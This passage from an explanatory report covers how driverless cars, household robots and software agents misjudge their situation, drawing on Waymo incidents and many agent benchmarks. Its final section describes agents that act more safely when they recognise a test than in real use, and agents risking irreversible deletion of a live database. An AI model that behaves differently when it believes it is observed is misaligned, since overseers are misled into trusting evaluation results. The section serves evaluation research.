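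The crash figures and the bus incidents can both be accurate, because Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour behind its school bus recall, and a crash rate counts only collisions. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that passing the buses was safe. If each pass had a 10 percent chance of a collision, there would still be a 28 percent chance of no collisions in 12 independent passes.

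To calculate a failure rate, we need to know how many times the cars met a stopped bus. Peña put Waymo's school bus encounters at thousands a week, which is too vague to use. The 23 documented passes in Austin would mean the cars failed about once in 870 encounters if there were 20,000 encounters, or once in 8,700 if there were 200,000. The count of 23 may also be too low, since it depends on cameras and reporting. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it considered other similar incidents likely because Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week.

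A comparison with people needs the same information about human drivers. In the January case in Austin, a Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus. People break this law too, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether they do so more often than Waymo's cars. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the company's filing does not give them.

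Errors in a fleet also cluster, which individual drivers' errors usually don't. The seven construction-zone entries on May 18 involved cars with the same driving system, so they are weaker evidence about the average error rate than seven unrelated mistakes would be. The rate can also change with a software release. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles when the August 2025 version introduced the school bus fault, and even a perfect crash record over those miles could not have revealed an error that the earlier versions did not make.

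## How do robots and software agents misjudge the situation they act in?

Robots and software agents, like driverless cars, act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. A mistake can therefore affect later steps, whereas a question-answering model that misreads a photograph gives one wrong answer and leaves the photograph unchanged. If a household robot mistakes detergent for sugar and adds it to a cup of tea, it will stir the tea and carry it to the guest unless it notices the error.

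The situation can also change while an agent is deciding what to do. A software agent may take several seconds to choose where to click, and in that time a page can finish loading or another user can edit a record. The agent then clicks based on a screenshot that is no longer accurate.

### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose making the tea takes 20 steps, the robot gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. If the steps succeed independently, the robot makes the tea correctly only about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰).

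Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, recommend this multiplication as a baseline for judging long tasks, but not as a description of how agents behave. Real steps depend on one another, so an agent may finish more or fewer tasks than the baseline predicts. A robot might make no errors in nine kitchens out of ten but get a fifth of its steps wrong in the tenth, which is badly lit. Its average is still 98 percent per step, but it finishes about 90 percent of its tasks. If its accuracy instead drops from 98 to 94 percent for the last ten steps because its own spills clutter the counter, it finishes only 44 percent.

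A robot succeeds more often if it can recover from its mistakes. If it notices and repairs half of them, its effective error rate falls to 1 percent per step, and it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as serving someone detergent.

An evaluator can test whether an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder by starting the agent at each stage from a correct state and comparing the results with an uninterrupted run. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test with 304 software bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5 percent when they built on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in a chain, 318 involved bugs that the same systems had fixed when starting from correct code. Luck may explain some of these, since an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next.

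Agents recover more easily from mistakes when they are alerted to them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost track of details when no error prompted them to check. Agents that misread a situation often get no error message. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that misinterpret an early command and then continue as though it had worked, so their understanding of the computer's state becomes increasingly inaccurate.

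### Following an instruction or repeating a movement

Researchers evaluate most vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many models complete more than 90 percent of the tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. A model can therefore score well by repeating a movement it has learned.

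In one test, researchers instructed the model to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the model grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, it reached for the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. It also made almost the same movement when they changed the instruction to "xxx". Reaching for a missing bottle is clearly a mistake, though fetching the dressing in response to "xxx" may be a fair guess if that is the only task the model has learned in this scene.

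These are individual examples, but tests in which objects were moved support them. When the target was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, two open models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded. The stronger π0.5 still succeeded sometimes when the target was moved up to about 0.4 units.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to LIBERO while keeping each task's goal. The table gives the task completion rates of three of the ten models tested.

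| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) | UniVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting position of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

On average across the ten models, changing the camera angle or arm position lowered success the most. Rewording the instruction lowered it by 25 points, the second-smallest drop. That could mean the models understood the new wording, or that they made little use of the instruction however it was worded.

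To distinguish these explanations, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on a group of tasks that involved picking out objects, and did clearly worse only on the long tasks. This test, the language equivalent of a blind baseline, shows that the pictures were usually enough to identify the task, but the model might still have followed an instruction for a different task.

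The researchers therefore changed the target within the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and the success rate fell almost to zero. Difficulty gripping the new object could have produced the same score, but in the recorded runs the models tended to carry out the original task. Together, the two tests are good evidence that these models were repeating learned movements.

Training data can encourage a robot to rely on what it sees instead of its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 percent of the time across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a version trained with them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the images almost determined the task.

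### What newer robot models have learned

Later models do better on these changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives LIBERO-Plus scores of 84.6 percent for π0.5 and 71.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model, trained on the official demonstrations, scores 87.8 percent, 2.1 points above π0.5. It adds that the method does not by itself solve the problem of changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of objects.

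*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot models with 22 disturbances to the cameras, instructions, position sensors, commands and scene. Success rates fell from 79–97 percent in normal runs to 40–63 percent in disturbed ones. The best model, π0.5, fell from 97.0 to 62.7 percent, and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 fell from 95.0 to 57.4 percent.

One disturbance added distracting content to the instruction. Even the mildest version cut OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5 percent of its normal success rate and AVA-VLA to 1.6 percent, while the other five models kept around 60 to 73 percent. Extra words could ruin OpenVLA-OFT's movements, so it clearly does not ignore language altogether, but it can still fail to follow what the text means.

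The five more robust models lost about the same share of their success whether the distraction was weak or strong. A stronger distraction should do more harm, so some of their loss may come from another difference between the normal and disturbed runs.

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues examined instructions about how to perform a task, such as which part of an object to grasp. They collected failed runs and had another model write a correction for each. They then repeated each run with the correction, with the opposite advice, or with no advice and a new random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

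Three general robot models succeeded on 12.8 percent of 390 previously failed runs when given the corrections, 11.8 percent when given the reversed corrections and 28.2 percent on plain retries. The comparison with retries is somewhat unfair because the runs with corrections kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison with reversed corrections avoids this problem and shows almost no benefit from the content of the corrections.

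Training the models on descriptions of each part of a movement increased how often their actions followed the direction in a correction from about 53 percent, where chance was 50 percent, to about 84 percent, but task success did not rise consistently. Park and colleagues also built tasks that required advice, such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier, and none of the models followed the advice reliably.

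### Working out where the camera is

A robot also has to track its position relative to the objects around it. *SAW-Bench* tests this with 786 videos recorded with smart glasses and 2,071 questions about them. The questions cover the wearer's location, the direction of the starting point, the shape of the route, the way back, changes in the scene and whether an action is physically possible.

The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.9 percent, while people scored 91.6 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 41.0 percent with the videos and 31.3 percent without them. Giving it a general written summary of the scene instead of the video left its overall score at 31.3 percent.

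Models often mistook a turn of the camera wearer's head for a change in walking direction. A robot that made this error could look left at a cupboard, conclude that it had turned left, and then set off the wrong way. But the test only required answers about recorded videos. A robot can move a little and check what changes, and its wheels and joints provide measurements that a video lacks. The models also received only two frames per second, and the results predate the strongest models of late 2026.

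### Hazards that appear during a household task

A robot can create a danger that did not exist when it received the instruction. For example, a robot wiping a counter can touch a plugged-in toaster with a wet cloth. It should unplug the toaster before wiping. If it unplugs the toaster afterwards, the kitchen ends up in the same state, so an evaluator who checks only the result will miss the danger.

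*IS-Bench* (2025) tests agents in 161 simulated home scenarios containing 388 safety risks. *EMBGuard* (2026) explains that some safety conditions apply before particular actions and others only at the end of the task. The agents in *IS-Bench* completed fewer than 40 percent of the tasks safely. Prompting them to reason about safety improved their safety by 9.3 percent on average but reduced task success by 9.4 percent. Caution has a similar drawback in question-answering models, but a robot that stops halfway may also leave a hazard behind, such as a pan on a lit stove.

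A system can recognise a hazard and still produce an unsafe plan. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes results from AGENTSAFE, a test that gives robots dangerous instructions. Even models that perceived the scene well rejected almost none of these instructions. This is the last of the four failures described at the start, in which a system has the relevant information but does not act on it.

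### Distracting and disturbed screens

Software agents can misjudge their situation when the screen contains something unrelated to the task. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier study, *Caution for the Environment*, in which pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chat messages distracted both general and specialised agents, and better perception did not consistently help.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without everyday disturbances such as overlays, slow loading, incoming calls and misleading labels. Six agents ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. A task counted as complete if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs.

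Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disturbances. The five web agents completed 14 to 43 percent fewer. Without disturbances, the two phone agents each completed 14 of 35 tasks (40.0 percent). With them, one completed 9 (25.7 percent) and the other completed 3 (8.6 percent), so the weaker agent's relative loss of 79 percent is a difference of only 11 tasks.

Timing disturbances reduced task completion by 35 percent, while changes in appearance reduced it by 16 percent. An agent can often find a button that looks different, but it must wait for a page to load before reading it.

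The agents also acted less safely. The share of runs with no unsafe actions fell from 98.6 to 78.6 percent for the agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and from 100 to 54.3 percent for the weaker phone agent. GPT-5.5 labeled the runs for safety, and its labels matched people's on 97 percent of a sample.

Counting a task as completed if any of three runs succeeds makes the agents look more dependable than they would be in use. The strongest web agent completed 71.4 percent of the disturbed tasks by this measure. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would succeed in only about 34 percent of single runs. But each run was limited to ten steps, so some agents may have failed because they ran out of steps while recovering.

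### Acting on an outdated screen

Most tests of software agents freeze the screen while the model thinks. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when the screen keeps changing. One agent succeeded in 96 percent of runs when a response at any time could still succeed, but in only 29 percent when it had a limited time to respond. The agent received the same images on the same schedule in both conditions.

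The delay alone doesn't explain such a failure. Chen and Wang separate four ways in which it can happen, each with a different remedy.

- Missed: the evidence disappears before the agent observes it. The agent needs to keep watching while it thinks.
- Stale: newer evidence has arrived, but the agent decides from the old image. It needs to update the pending decision.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it, but the screen changes before the application receives it. A shorter gap between commitment and delivery would help.
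- Late: the action arrives after the deadline. The whole process has to be faster.

In one task, Qwen3.8-27B had to click on a moving balloon. If the balloon moves at 16 pixels per second and the model takes five seconds to respond, a click on the balloon's original position misses by 80 pixels. The model never hit the balloon by clicking on its original position at 4, 8 or 16 pixels per second. When the researchers updated the position just before the click, the model hit the balloon in all 100 trials at each speed, although it took just as long to respond. It had missed earlier only because the coordinates were out of date, not because it chose the wrong target.

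This kind of update works when the goal stays the same. If a trading signal reverses from "buy" to "sell", new coordinates for the "buy" button are useless, and the agent has to decide again. Chen and Wang designed their five tasks to change at critical moments, so the drop from 96 to 29 percent doesn't show how often agents fail on ordinary screens, many of which don't change.

An agent can also capture the screen before the interface is ready for the next decision, which *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls a premature observation. After clicking "save", an agent might see the old page, conclude that the click failed and click again. Waiting longer after every action would prevent this but waste time whenever the page was ready sooner.

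### Records that change during the task

Outdated information is harder to notice when the screen looks normal. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to book a clinic appointment. After the model had seen a session's location, the software changed it without notice. The model could still find the new location by returning to the original page.

Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 cases with no further information, and in 2 of 16 with a reminder to check and a link to the page. When the confirmation page showed the current location, it booked correctly in 15 of 16.

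In a second task, the agents had to approve insurance claims under a reimbursement limit that changed partway through:

approved amount = the smaller of (claim − deductible) and the current limit

A claim of 900 with a deductible of 100 should pay 800 if the limit is 1,000, but only 600 if the limit has dropped to 600.

| Model | Correct without a new view of the policy | Correct with the current policy shown again |
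|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 returned to the policy without a reminder here, although it had failed to do the equivalent in the clinic task. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted it to check. The table is not a fair ranking because the samples are small and Gemini received its images differently from the Claude models.

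The failures also do not show that a model ignored an update it knew about, because nobody had announced one. Whether it should have checked depends on how often such records change. Suppose a wrong booking is 100 times as bad as having to check. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one location in 100 changes during a booking. The agent should check if one in 20 changes, but checking every time would be wasteful if only one in 1,000 does. Showing the agent the current value when it decides removes the need to check.

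### What a long history does to an agent

As a task continues, the record of past observations and actions grows, and software often shortens it to fit the context window. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents that use a command line, describes a case in which 98.3 percent of attempts to summarise the full history failed. The agents kept only a short fragment of the history, repeated work they had already finished, and took 30 turns on average instead of 22.

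Keeping an agent's full history also has a disadvantage, because that history includes the agent's own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B made fewer errors when it could see only its most recent turns. This worked because the task did not depend on earlier turns. In contrast, Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that success on artificial tasks such as tracking account balances declined faster when the history was shortened. Removing old turns can therefore help if they contain only errors, but it can harm the agent if they also contain facts or reasoning it still needs.

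Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. One wrong balance can make every later balance wrong even if the later arithmetic is correct, so the agents may not have become worse at individual steps. Most of the nine models were old by 2026, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The paper's forecasts for other benchmarks deserve little weight, because it projects 42 percent success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61 percent per step, while 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2 percent.

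### Mistaking real use for a test

An agent's context also includes whether it is working in a test or on a live system. A practice copy of a company's database can look exactly like the real one, so the agent may see almost no evidence either way and have to rely on its expectations. If nearly all its training took place in simulations, it may expect another simulation.

Even a well-founded belief may not justify a risky action. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that a database is a practice copy. If deleting the live database would be 1,000 times as bad as asking, the agent should still ask before deleting anything.

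The opposite problem arises when an agent recognises a test and behaves more carefully than it would in real use. Suppose it acts safely in 99 percent of the tests it recognises and 80 percent of those it does not. If it recognises 60 percent of them, it will act safely in 91.4 percent of all tests but only 80 percent of real tasks, provided it never mistakes real use for a test. Evaluators can measure this recognition by mixing records of tests and real use and having the model estimate which are which. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, they also need to compare how the agent acts on matched tasks with and without signs of a test.
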